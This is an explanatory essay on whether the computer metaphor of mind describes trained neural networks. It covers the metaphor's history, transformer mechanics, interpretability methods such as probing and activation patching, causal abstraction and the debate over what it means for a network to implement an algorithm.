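# Whether the computer metaphor of mind describes trained neural networks

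## The computer picture of the mind and the workings of a trained network

The computer metaphor of mind is the idea that a mind works as a computer does. In this picture, a processor runs a program one step at a time, memory holds symbols until the program uses them, an operating system divides up the work, and the system stores an explicit statement of its goal. People have described human thought in these terms since the 1940s and have argued about the description for almost as long.

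The argument about the computer picture of the mind also extends to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, made of a very large number of simple arithmetic operations whose strengths training has adjusted. Because these models write code and hold conversations, they might seem to contain the parts that the computer picture describes. When a trained network answers a question, does anything inside it deserve to be called a program, a memory address, a supervisor or a goal?

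Whether the computer metaphor describes a trained network depends on how the network's own states and operations are organised, not on the hardware that runs it. A language model runs on ordinary computer chips, with its numbers in ordinary memory, but so does a weather simulation, and that does not show that storms follow instructions.

### A small program

A stored-program computer is a machine in which a processor fetches instructions from an addressable memory that also holds the data, and carries them out in order. An address is a number that picks out one place in the memory, much as a house number picks out a house. Suppose the task is to add the numbers at addresses 20 and 21 and to put the sum at address 22. The memory might look like this before the machine starts:

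| Address | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | copy the number at address 20 into the processor |
| 1 | add the number at address 21 to it |
| 2 | copy the result to address 22 |
| 3 | stop |
| 20 | 7 |
| 21 | 5 |
| 22 | 0 |

The first four rows are the program, with one instruction in each row. The processor keeps a counter with the address of the next instruction. The counter starts at 0, so the processor fetches the instruction there, copies in the 7 and moves the counter to 1. It fetches the next instruction, adds the 5 and now has 12. The third instruction stores the 12 at address 22, and the fourth stops the program.

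Replacing the 7 with 700 makes the same four instructions yield 705. Changing "add" to "subtract" makes the program yield 2 from the original data. Moving the 7 to address 30 breaks the program, because the first instruction reads whatever is stored at a particular address. The instructions are also coded numbers, stored in the same memory as the 7 and the 5, and another program can copy or alter them. Whether a number is an instruction or a piece of data depends on how the processor uses it.

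A real computer has many programs sharing a few processors. An operating system, itself a program, gives each program a turn on a processor, assigns it a range of memory addresses, and takes the processor back when the turn ends.

### How the machine became a picture of the mind

The comparison between minds and computers is older than the computing machine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, Hassabis and two other scientists wrote comments for Alan Turing's centenary in 2012. In his, Brooks recalls that Turing's 1936 theory of computation started from a person. A "computer" was then someone who did calculations with pencil and paper, and Turing abstracted that person's actions into a formal device, the Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

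In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) used logic and Turing's notion of computation to explain neural mechanisms. This approach was new, although biophysicists were already doing mathematical work on neural networks, as Piccinini (2004) points out. McCulloch and Pitts started from the observation that a neuron either fires or does not, much as a proposition is either true or false. In their simplified model, a neuron fires when enough excitatory inputs reach it together and no inhibitory input does, and each connection adds a delay of one time unit. Any such network without loops is equivalent to a logical formula.

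Their worked example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while longer contact produces only cold. Let H and C stand for the firing of a heat receptor and a cold receptor, and let t count time in steps:

heat felt at t = H(t−1), or [C(t−3) and not C(t−2)]

cold felt at t = C(t−2) and C(t−1)

A one-step touch of cold makes the second half of the first line true three steps later, so the "heat" neuron fires. The "cold" neuron does not fire, because it needs two steps of contact in a row. A few model neurons can implement both lines. McCulloch and Pitts also claimed that such nets, given a tape and a way to read and write on it, can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, and that the fundamental relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic. They were more cautious about learning. Their calculus assumes a net whose structure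 never changes. They showed that a fixed net with loops could imitate a changing one, but said explicitly that they did not consider this formal equivalence a factual explanation of how learning happens.

In 1945, John von Neumann used their notation in the first widely circulated description of a stored-program computer. He wrote of the machine's "organs" and "neurons" and himself compared it to the nervous system. So the design that people later took as a model of the brain was itself partly based on a model of the brain. Brooks calls the result a cul-de-sac, in which computing and brain science take their metaphors from each other.

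From the mid-1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon based a research programme on the analogy. They wrote programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles by rearranging symbols, and compared the programs' steps with what people said when thinking aloud about similar puzzles. By 1976 they proposed that a physical system that manipulates symbols has what general intelligence requires. Their General Problem Solver also added the idea of a goal to the computer picture of the mind. It stored a description of the situation to be reached, compared this with the current situation, and picked an operation that would reduce the difference.

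### Six claims

The picture that came out of this history combines six claims about how a system works. Their short names are in italics.

1. The system carries out an *algorithm*, a finite recipe of definite steps that leads from an input to an output. The four instructions above are a recipe for addition, and the machine's successive states follow it.
2. It holds information as discrete *symbols at addresses*. The 7 sits in one place and the 5 in another, and a change to one leaves the other alone.
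3. It has a *separate program*, distinct from the data that the program works on. Someone can point to the instructions, exchange them for others and keep the numbers.
4. It works *one step at a time*. The addition cannot begin until the 7 has arrived in the processor.
5. It has a *supervisor* that allocates the work, as an operating system does among programs.
6. It has a *stored goal*, an explicit item that the rest of the system serves, like the target description in the General Problem Solver.

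Any of these claims can hold while another fails. An adding circuit built from logic gates carries out an algorithm, but it has no separate program that could be replaced. A graphics chip has a separate program but applies it to thousands of numbers at once. Even the little adding machine satisfies only the first four claims, because it needs no supervisor so long as it runs a single program, and its memory contains no statement that the aim is a sum. The nets of McCulloch and Pitts satisfy the first claim and hardly any of the rest, since many neurons can fire at once and changing what a net computes requires rewiring it.

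Much of the disagreement over whether the brain "is a computer" arises because people have different items on this list in mind. In the centenary comments, Brooks and the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis disagree about the first. Brooks worries that Turing's kind of computation is too narrow for creatures whose responses keep changing the world they respond to, while Hassabis urges researchers to look for the brain's algorithms and borrow them. In the same comments, the biologist Dennis Bray objects to the third item because he thinks mind and brain are not two things as software and hardware are. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua objects to the fourth. He writes that signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in the brain than in a modern processor, and that the brain compensates with layers that work in parallel.

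### What a transformer does with a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Suppose one receives the words "The dogs near the gate" and has to continue the sentence. An English speaker would expect a plural verb such as "are", because the subject is "dogs", although the nearest noun, "gate", is singular.

The text first becomes a row of five tokens, which are words or pieces of words in the model's fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. The model also encodes word order, in ways that differ between designs. Each of the five positions then has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the network's layers change little by little.

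Every layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to what is already there. If hₖ stands for the residual stream after layer k, and if one leaves out a rescaling step, then

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

The stream at any layer is the sum of the original token vectors and everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, treats this sum as central to such research because it lets an investigator ask what each component contributed.

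Attention moves information between positions. An attention part has many heads that work in parallel, and each head turns the vector at every position into three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. To update the last position, "gate", a head multiplies the query there with the key at each position up to and including "gate", entry by entry, and sums the products to get one score per position. It divides each score by the square root of the key's length, and the softmax function turns the scaled scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scaled scores of 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1 for the five tokens would give weights of about 0.04, 0.78, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.11. The head adds up the values in those proportions and writes the result into the stream at "gate". Most of what arrives there comes from "dogs", and it can include the information that the subject is plural.

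The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one table of numbers to make a much longer vector, passes every entry through a simple non-linear function (the original design sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second table to return to the original length. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing and combining information across positions, while the MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

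After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "gate" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Are" might get 0.3 and "is" 0.02. This run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it predicts one next token. The surrounding software picks a token according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and another pass begins. A long answer takes thousands of passes. In many current systems, the model writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Later passes can use this reasoning because every token the model has written is part of their input.

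The numbers in all these tables are the weights. A large model has billions of them, and no programmer chose their values. They start out random. During training, the model processes a great deal of text and predicts each next token. The loss measures how bad a prediction was, and is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "are" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.8 it would be 0.22. The training software uses calculus to find which direction to nudge each weight so that the loss falls, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. Barez and colleagues say that people specify how the models learn, but not what they learn.

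For that reason, the wiring diagram leaves most of the six claims open. It shows that each pass goes through a fixed series of layers. But two transformers with the same diagram and different weights can do entirely different things, so it takes experiments to find out whether a particular one has developed something like a symbol or a goal.

### Four ways of looking inside

An experimenter can record every number in the network, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Many neurons, which are single entries in the long vector inside an MLP, respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks encode more properties than they have dimensions. So instead of studying single neurons, the obvious unit, researchers look for features. These are properties of the input or context that a network encodes, often as a direction in its activations, the vectors it computes along the way. If "the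 subject is plural" is a feature with direction φ, then the strength of the activation along φ measures how strongly the property is present, and adding more of φ should push the model towards plural verbs. Barez and colleagues regard such directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and there are well-documented exceptions.

Probing is the simplest method. A researcher records the activations at one layer for many sentences, some with singular subjects and some with plural ones, and trains a small separate classifier to tell the two groups apart using only those activations. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the subject's number in a form the classifier can use. This does not show that the network uses the information, because the probe would succeed just as well if every later layer ignored it. A successful probe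 is therefore weak evidence that the network has a representation in the sense relevant to the six claims, which is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on "The dog near the gate" and saves one internal activation, say the vector at "dog" after layer 10. The researcher then runs the model on the plural sentence and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. Suppose the model's score for "are" is 3 higher than its score for "is" in the plural sentence and 3 lower in the singular one. If the patch moves the difference from 3 to −2.4, replacing that single vector has produced 90 per cent of the whole change, so the later computation evidently depends on it. Repeating the patch at every layer and position gives a map of where the information travels,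 but Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real causal path and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

Ablation removes a component or direction from the network to see what depends on it. The researcher can set an attention head's output to zero or to its average over many inputs, or can delete one direction φ of length 1 from the activation h by replacing h with h − (φ·h)φ. If the model then starts to confuse "is" and "are" but otherwise behaves as before, the removed part contributed to subject-verb agreement. A null result is harder to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which is called the "hydra effect". Impaired performance can also mislead, since a crude deletion may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

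All three methods require the researcher to guess in advance what to look for. Sparse feature dictionaries reduce that need. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second and smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which the list of directions φ is very long but only a few of the strengths α differ from zero for any one input. Its training rewards it for reproducing h accurately and for using few directions. The researcher then looks at the texts that activate each direction most strongly and gives it a label. Dictionaries of this kind have yielded millions of features from large models, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons, and some of them change the model's behaviour when a researcher turns them up or down. But the label is a human guess, and according to Barez and colleagues many of the extracted features may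 be illusory or play no causal part. A dictionary is best taken as a list of candidates for patching and ablation to test.

Researchers join such findings into a circuit, a part of the network's computation in which the nodes are components or features and the links show how information flows between them. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one particular token. Barez and colleagues report that the computation behind behaviour spanning many tokens remains difficult to summarise, and a chain of thought can be thousands of tokens long. For now, researchers understand single forward passes much better than long stretches of reasoning.

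## What makes something a computer that carries out an algorithm

In one sense every neural network carries out an algorithm, because a forward pass is a finite list of multiplications and additions in a fixed order. But that list has the same form whether the network has learned arithmetic or still has random weights. People who say that a network sorts a list, or adds the units before the tens, mean that its many small operations amount to a shorter procedure, with steps that a person could follow. Philosophers have argued for decades about what would make such a claim true, and a mathematical result from 2025 has reopened the argument for trained networks.

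### Two senses of "computer"

The older dispute over whether brains are computers is partly about what "computer" means. To a computer scientist, a computer is physical machinery that can in principle compute any computable function, meaning any function whose values an algorithm can work out. This usage goes back to 1936, when Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each defined an algorithm precisely and their definitions turned out to cover the same functions. A computer in this sense doesn't need silicon, a central processor or sequential operation, and computer scientists use the word literally when they speak of DNA computers and quantum computers.

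A computer must be able to compute any computable function. If computing one were enough, every thrown ball would be a computer, because a ball follows a parabola and the formula for a parabola is computable. But the ball can only produce the values of its own path, whereas a laptop with enough time and memory can produce the values of every computable function.

In everyday use, and in much of psychology and neuroscience, a computer is a human-made device that processes inputs in sequence to produce outputs, usually following the design von Neumann described in 1945. Brains are not computers in this sense, since nobody built them and their cells work in parallel. On this view, someone who says the brain is literally a computer and someone who calls the comparison hopeless can both be right, because they mean different things by "computer".

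The case for calling brains computers in the computer scientist's sense has three parts, and they are not equally strong. Brains are physical, which few brain scientists would deny. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program that a laptop can, if time and patience allow. That is true, but it describes what people do when they deliberately follow written rules, with the paper as their memory. It gives no information about how the same person recognises a face. The remaining part is that real neural circuits can probably do whatever artificial ones can, and that mathematicians have proved artificial networks able to compute any computable function. The proof concerns networks with suitable weights, unlimited precision and unlimited running time. It does not follow that a particular network, with weights that came from training or from growth, has this power. (The neuroscientist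 Romain Brette's objection that a computer must be programmable belongs to the third of the six claims, the separate program.)

Even if all three parts succeed, they leave open which algorithm a given system carries out. Knowing that a laptop can run any program doesn't tell us which one it is running. Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of ten whole numbers, all between 1 and 10, contains each number exactly once. One program sorts the list and compares it with the numbers 1 to 10 in order. Another checks the list for duplicates. The two programs always give the same answer, and a machine running either one is a computer in both senses of the word, so settling what "computer" means doesn't tell us which program a machine is running.

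At least one claim in neuroscience that a brain carries out a particular algorithm has passed a test it could have failed. *Is the Brain a Computer?*, by the neuroscientist Halassa, describes how a fly in a crosswind works out which way it is really travelling. Activity across a row of neurons forms a wave whose peak encodes a direction by its position and a length by its height, so each wave represents an arrow. Adding four such waves adds four arrows. The calculation gives the right direction only if the four waves reach the next set of neurons at particular offsets from one another, and researchers found those offsets in a map of the fly's synapses. Halassa also notes that rivers and pendulums obey equations. Showing that a system carries out an algorithm therefore requires more than a description that fits, and philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what else is required.

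### The rock and the wall

An early answer was that a system implements an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped to the algorithm's states so that the two sequences match. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had once defended a view of this kind, argued that this definition makes the idea of implementation empty.

1. A system implements an algorithm if its physical states, under some mapping, follow one another in the order that the algorithm prescribes.
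2. An ordinary object such as a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because its surroundings keep changing it.
3. A mapping may group any physical states together and count them as one state of the algorithm, however little they have in common.
4. So for any sequence of algorithm states, one can pair the rock's first state with the first item, its second state with the second item, and so on to the end.
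5. Under that mapping the rock passes through the algorithm's states in the right order. It therefore implements the algorithm, and so does everything else.

A traffic light alternates between red and green, while a rock warming in the sun goes from 15.0 to 15.1, 15.2 and 15.3 degrees. If "red" means 15.0 or 15.2 degrees and "green" means 15.1 or 15.3, then the rock has also gone through red, green, red, green. Putnam used this kind of argument against the theory that having a mind means implementing the right computation. If rocks implement every computation, the theory implies that they have minds.

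In 1992, John Searle argued from the premise that physics contains no 0s and 1s, so a physical state counts as a symbol only because someone has assigned it that role. He added that a large enough object has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them will match the structure of any program. His example was the wall behind his desk, which would contain a pattern matching the word processor WordStar. Since nothing in the physics favours one assignment over another, he concluded that whether the wall runs a program depends on an observer and is not a fact about the wall itself.

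*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) notes that both arguments treat the state of the computation as a single undivided item and place few requirements on the mapping. David Chalmers challenged both assumptions in 1996. The rock's mapping covers only the states the rock actually went through. A real traffic light would turn from red to green on any day, while the rock's "red" led to "green" only because the rock kept warming. Chalmers saw that requiring the right "what if" behaviour was not enough, since an object with a reliable clock and a dial for its starting state could still count as any simple automaton. So he also required the state of the computation to have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the algorithm specifies. The small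 adding machine described earlier meets this condition because changing one stored number changes the sum to match, whereas changing part of a rock would have no such result.

### Implementation as causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues keep Chalmers's idea that implementing an algorithm means having the same causal structure, and they define "same" precisely. They use causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable's value from other variables. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any program can be written as a causal model. A neural network already is one, with its activations as the variables. Intervening on a model means setting a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual rule, and then computing the variables that depend on it as usual.

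Let L be the detailed model, such as a network, and H the simpler one, such as an algorithm. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a second map ω translates interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention, making it in the algorithm and running that. If the two always agree, the algorithm correctly predicts what the network does, both normally and when someone alters its insides. In the strictest version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of network variables. These groups don't overlap, and some network variables may not belong to any group.

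A small example uses a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation, so that two matching pairs or two mismatched pairs get a "yes". Humans and chimpanzees can learn it, and some researchers have argued that it requires a mind that handles symbols. The obvious algorithm uses a gate called XNOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. With four inputs A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1:

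B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)

C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built neural network for the same task. Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The second layer uses only the sums p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. Its four units hold max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these values, subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two, and sets a negative result to zero:

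y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

The network's answer is 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is greater than 0. Under the proposed mapping, B₁ is 1 when the units h₁ and h₂ are equal, and B₂ is 1 when h₃ and h₄ are equal. The second layer doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

For the input (1,0,1,0), the first layer is also (1,0,1,0), so p and q are both 1. The sum inside the output unit is 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, so y is 0 and the answer is 1, which is correct because both pairs are mismatched. For the input (1,0,1,1), where the last two entries are equal, h₃ and h₄ are both 0. Copying these two values into the first run is a case of activation patching, known in this literature as an interchange intervention. The first layer becomes (1,0,0,0), so p is 1, q is 0, and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which changes the answer to 0. In the algorithm, setting B₂ to 1 while B₁ stays at 0 also changes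 C from 1 to 0.

Both 0.99 terms must be negative, as they are in the formula *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives for a larger version of this network. With plus signs, (1,0,1,0) would give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer, and the patch would not change that answer.

Since p and q can only be 0 or 1, four cases cover every input and every patch of this kind:

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | Network's answer | C in the algorithm |
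|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So the algorithm is an abstraction of this network. The claim that the network compares each pair and then compares the results has a definite meaning, and an experiment could have refuted it.

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of units. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on a version of this task, they found no separate groups for B₁ and B₂. They found the algorithm only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the same activations along new axes. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a network that stores two binary values along axes tilted by 20 degrees, rather than one value per unit. The pair (1,1) becomes (1.28, 0.60)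 and the pair (0,1) becomes (0.34, 0.94). Suppose an experimenter wants to change only the first value from 1 to 0. Copying just the first unit's activation from the second case into the first gives (0.34, 0.60), which rotates back to about (0.12, 0.68) and matches neither pair. Copying along the tilted axis gives exactly (0,1) after rotating back.

Nobody knows the right axes of a trained network in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns them. Given a candidate algorithm and many pairs of inputs, it computes the algorithm's output after each swap, then rotates the axes until the network's outputs after the matching swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The share of swaps on which the outputs agree is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. It rarely reaches 100 per cent for large language models, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language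 Models* describes the aim of such work as approximate causal abstraction.

If a network follows the XNOR algorithm except on one unusual input, a more complicated algorithm that included this exception would fit the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it may predict more and because the wider system may correct the exception as an error.

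### Every network, every algorithm

If a researcher may rotate the activations before looking for the algorithm, we have to ask which other redescriptions are allowed. Geiger and colleagues give an example that shows why. In a second circuit for the same task, one unit D₁ compares the first pair, another unit D₂ computes the whole answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂, so nothing in the circuit depends on D₁. Yet a one-to-one relabelling turns this circuit into the XNOR algorithm: let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be XNOR(D₁, D₂). For (1,0,1,0), D₁ is 0 and D₂ is 1, so B₂ is 0, which is correct because the second pair doesn't match.

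The difficulty appears when an experimenter intervenes. To imitate setting B₁ to 1, the experimenter must set D₁ to 1 and also rebuild D₂ so that it compares only the last two inputs. The result agrees with the algorithm, but the experimenter has supplied much of the algorithm by rebuilding the circuit.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping may be any reversible function of each layer's activations, every network implements every algorithm for the task it solves, under five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must always produce different activations in each layer, so that no information about the input is lost. Every possible output must be reachable from some state of each layer. The network must be big enough, with its layers in a suitable order, for the algorithm's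 steps to fit into it. And the network must solve the task. The first four conditions are mild, and Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers almost certainly meet the second if one ignores rounding.

If a layer's activations still determine the whole input, a sufficiently complicated function can recover the input from them, calculate any intermediate value an algorithm might call for, and output that value as a coordinate. If the layer can also lead to any output, the same function can map each swapped combination of coordinates to a state from which the network gives the required answer.

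This result is stronger than Putnam's. His mapping matched a rock to only one sequence of events, whereas these mappings hold under interventions and give each variable its own place, which is most of what Chalmers asked for. Geiger and colleagues accept that the result applies to their own account and probably to earlier causal accounts too. It doesn't support Putnam's claim about the rock, since a rock does not solve the task.

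Sutter and colleagues then tried to find such mappings in practice, using a reversible neural network as the mapping. They began with a version of the two-pairs task and a small three-layer network. With rotations alone, agreement fell sharply in the third layer. Earlier work had taken this drop as a sign of where the network keeps the two comparisons. With the more powerful reversible network, agreement was nearly perfect in all three layers. It still passed 80 per cent when the three-layer network had random weights and could not do the task.

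The same happened with language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first or second, and outputs the other name. Among the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, those with 160 and 410 million weights learned this task and those with 31 and 70 million did not. The powerful mapping aligned the algorithm with all of them, and reached 100 per cent even on untrained models.

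A score of 100 per cent on an untrained model is hard to interpret as a discovery about the model. The random weights scramble the sentence but preserve its information, and the mapping, which has up to eight layers, learns to unscramble it and supply the answer. A further experiment supports this interpretation: agreement was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the mapping's training sentences. A mapping that had found a general procedure for comparing names should have worked on new ones.

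Sutter and colleagues also failed to fit some algorithms. One candidate for the two-pairs task first copies an input and then computes the answer in a single step. All three kinds of mapping they tried reached only about 50 per cent on it, no better than guessing. They suspect that their mapping was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

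### Restricting the mapping and testing it on new cases

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, and most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations. One reason, besides convenience, is that each part of a transformer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a table of weights, so it can directly use information that lies along a direction, but not information that takes eight layers to decode. The results of Sutter and colleagues also support the restriction. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, which begins to master the names task at around step 3,000 of its training, agreement under a linear mapping rises with the model's ability, whereas agreement under the eight-layer mapping is nearly perfect from the start.

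Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which implies that they too had learned part of the task. It would also be circular to look only for linear encodings and then use the results to show that networks encode things linearly. As exceptions, Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the position. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable of an algorithm in a non-linear way, but researchers have mostly searched for linear encodings.

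The other reply is to test whether the algorithm predicts behavior in new cases. Suppose a child does well on the two-pairs task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If she has learned the XNOR algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, what she learned was specific to faces. Geiger and colleagues want to apply the same test to networks. They cite Huang and others, who used only linear mappings to find the variables behind tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers. Those variables helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the question changed in an irrelevant way, for example from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The mappings that Sutter and colleagues found for the names task fail this kind of test.

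Geiger and colleagues don't use either reply to narrow the definition of implementation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm for which some mapping exists, because each such mapping gives real control over the network's behaviour. But they deny that every implementation explains much. Researchers almost always want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after more training, rather than understand one fixed list of inputs and outputs. A mapping can help with this only if it uses states that the system's own workings produce and respond to. Whether such states count as representations is a further question.

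The distinction is sensible, but it creates a problem for the computer picture of the mind. If "carries out an algorithm" has only the minimal meaning, the first of the six claims is true of nearly any network that solves its task, and it is true for every suitable algorithm at once, so it gives no reason to prefer one account of the network to another. The claim becomes informative when a researcher names the algorithm, limits the mapping's complexity in advance, and shows that the match holds for inputs not used to find it. The hand-built network meets this standard, while an untrained Pythia model does not. A trained language model may meet it for some tasks but not for others.

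### What experiments can settle

Even with sensible restrictions, there may be no single right answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This holds whether researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, or start with a circuit and try to interpret it.

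Sun and Toneva therefore ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then compare activations to see whether a network resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other network. If it doesn't, the two probably share an algorithm. The method gives a score from 0 to 1.

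Sun and Toneva tested the method on checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms into transformers by hand, four that sort and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against one another on average, while sorting algorithms scored 0.01 against counting algorithms. For the names task, earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. The two families scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. Two of the Pythia models looked more like GPT-2 than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. Their comparison of activations is linear, so it relies on the same assumption as the rotations.

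How many experiments a claim about a mechanism requires is the subject of He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They imagine all the mechanisms that would make the claim false and find the one that is hardest to distinguish from the real mechanism with the experiments available. The average information per experiment that separates the two is D*. If D* is zero, no number of experiments can establish the claim. Otherwise, keeping the risk of a false claim at or below α takes on average at least

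log(1/α) / D*

experiments. With α at 5 per cent the numerator is about 3, so a D* of 0.1 means at least 30 experiments and a D* of 0.001 means at least 3,000.

He and colleagues showed that the zero case does occur. They built one network with loops and another without, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input at a given delay, so observing inputs and outputs at that delay can never tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

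He and colleagues also examined trained networks with the same behaviour. Thirty small recurrent networks learned to track whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or an even number of 1s, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then copied the values of some units from a run on one input into a run on another, looking for the smallest set of units that made the network give the first input's answer at least 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. On a version of the names task, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models with the same design needed two each. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95 per cent, models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training needed either two or three heads. The number needed in one model changed from two to three and back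 during the second half of its training.

For seven larger language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, they registered 223 claims about circuits and predicted how many interventions each would need before they began. They established 220 of the claims, and for 89 per cent of these the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. Claims close to the threshold need many interventions, since halving the distance to it roughly quadruples the number.

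These certificates are about sets of whole components, so they don't depend on a learned mapping that could perform the computation instead of the network, and the triviality result does not undermine them. But they don't establish which algorithm the network carries out. If we know that two heads carry the answer, we know where to intervene, but more than one algorithm could have put the answer there. Trained networks with the same design can also differ in which components carry the answer, so a circuit found in one is only a hypothesis about another.

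## Representation and distributed storage

In the small adding machine, each number has its own address. If a trained network stores information the same way, each piece of information it holds about a sentence should have its own location, where a researcher could find and change it without affecting the rest. Some critics of the computer metaphor doubt that minds work on stored information about the world at all. Their arguments concern brains and animals, and only some of them apply to networks.

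### The steam engine and the programmer

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two ways of keeping a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed. A programmer might build a device that measures the speed and the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the throttle valve, moves it and starts again. James Watt's governor controls the speed without calculating, using a spindle geared to the flywheel that carries two hinged arms with weights on their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

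In an idealised governor that turns steadily, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (lω²)

where l is the length of the arms, ω is the turning rate in radians per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms 30 centimetres long hang at about 34 degrees at one turn per second and at about 68 degrees at one and a half. It is tempting to say that the angle represents the speed, but van Gelder denied it. He thought that a correlation was not enough, and this one holds exactly only while the speed is steady, because the arms lag behind any change. The arms also alter the speed while the speed alters the arms, so at no moment has one process finished and handed a result to the other. In his view, equations for how the two quantities change together explain the governor completely, and cognition may resemble the governor more than the programmer's device.

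William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed. The two philosophers agree about how the governor moves, so their dispute is largely about what "representation" means. Bechtel is right if a representation is a state that a system uses because of the information it carries, since the valve linkage works only because the angle follows the speed. A stricter definition also requires that the state can occur without its usual cause, as when someone pictures an aeroplane while looking at a wall. The angle does not meet this definition, because nothing inside the governor can lift the arms while the engine is stopped.

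A forward pass lacks the continuous mutual influence that van Gelder's argument depends on. Within a pass, layer 10 affects layer 11 but not the reverse, so each state is complete before the next operation uses it. Text generation does involve a loop, since each new token becomes part of the input, but it proceeds in separate steps.

### Timing, senders and receivers

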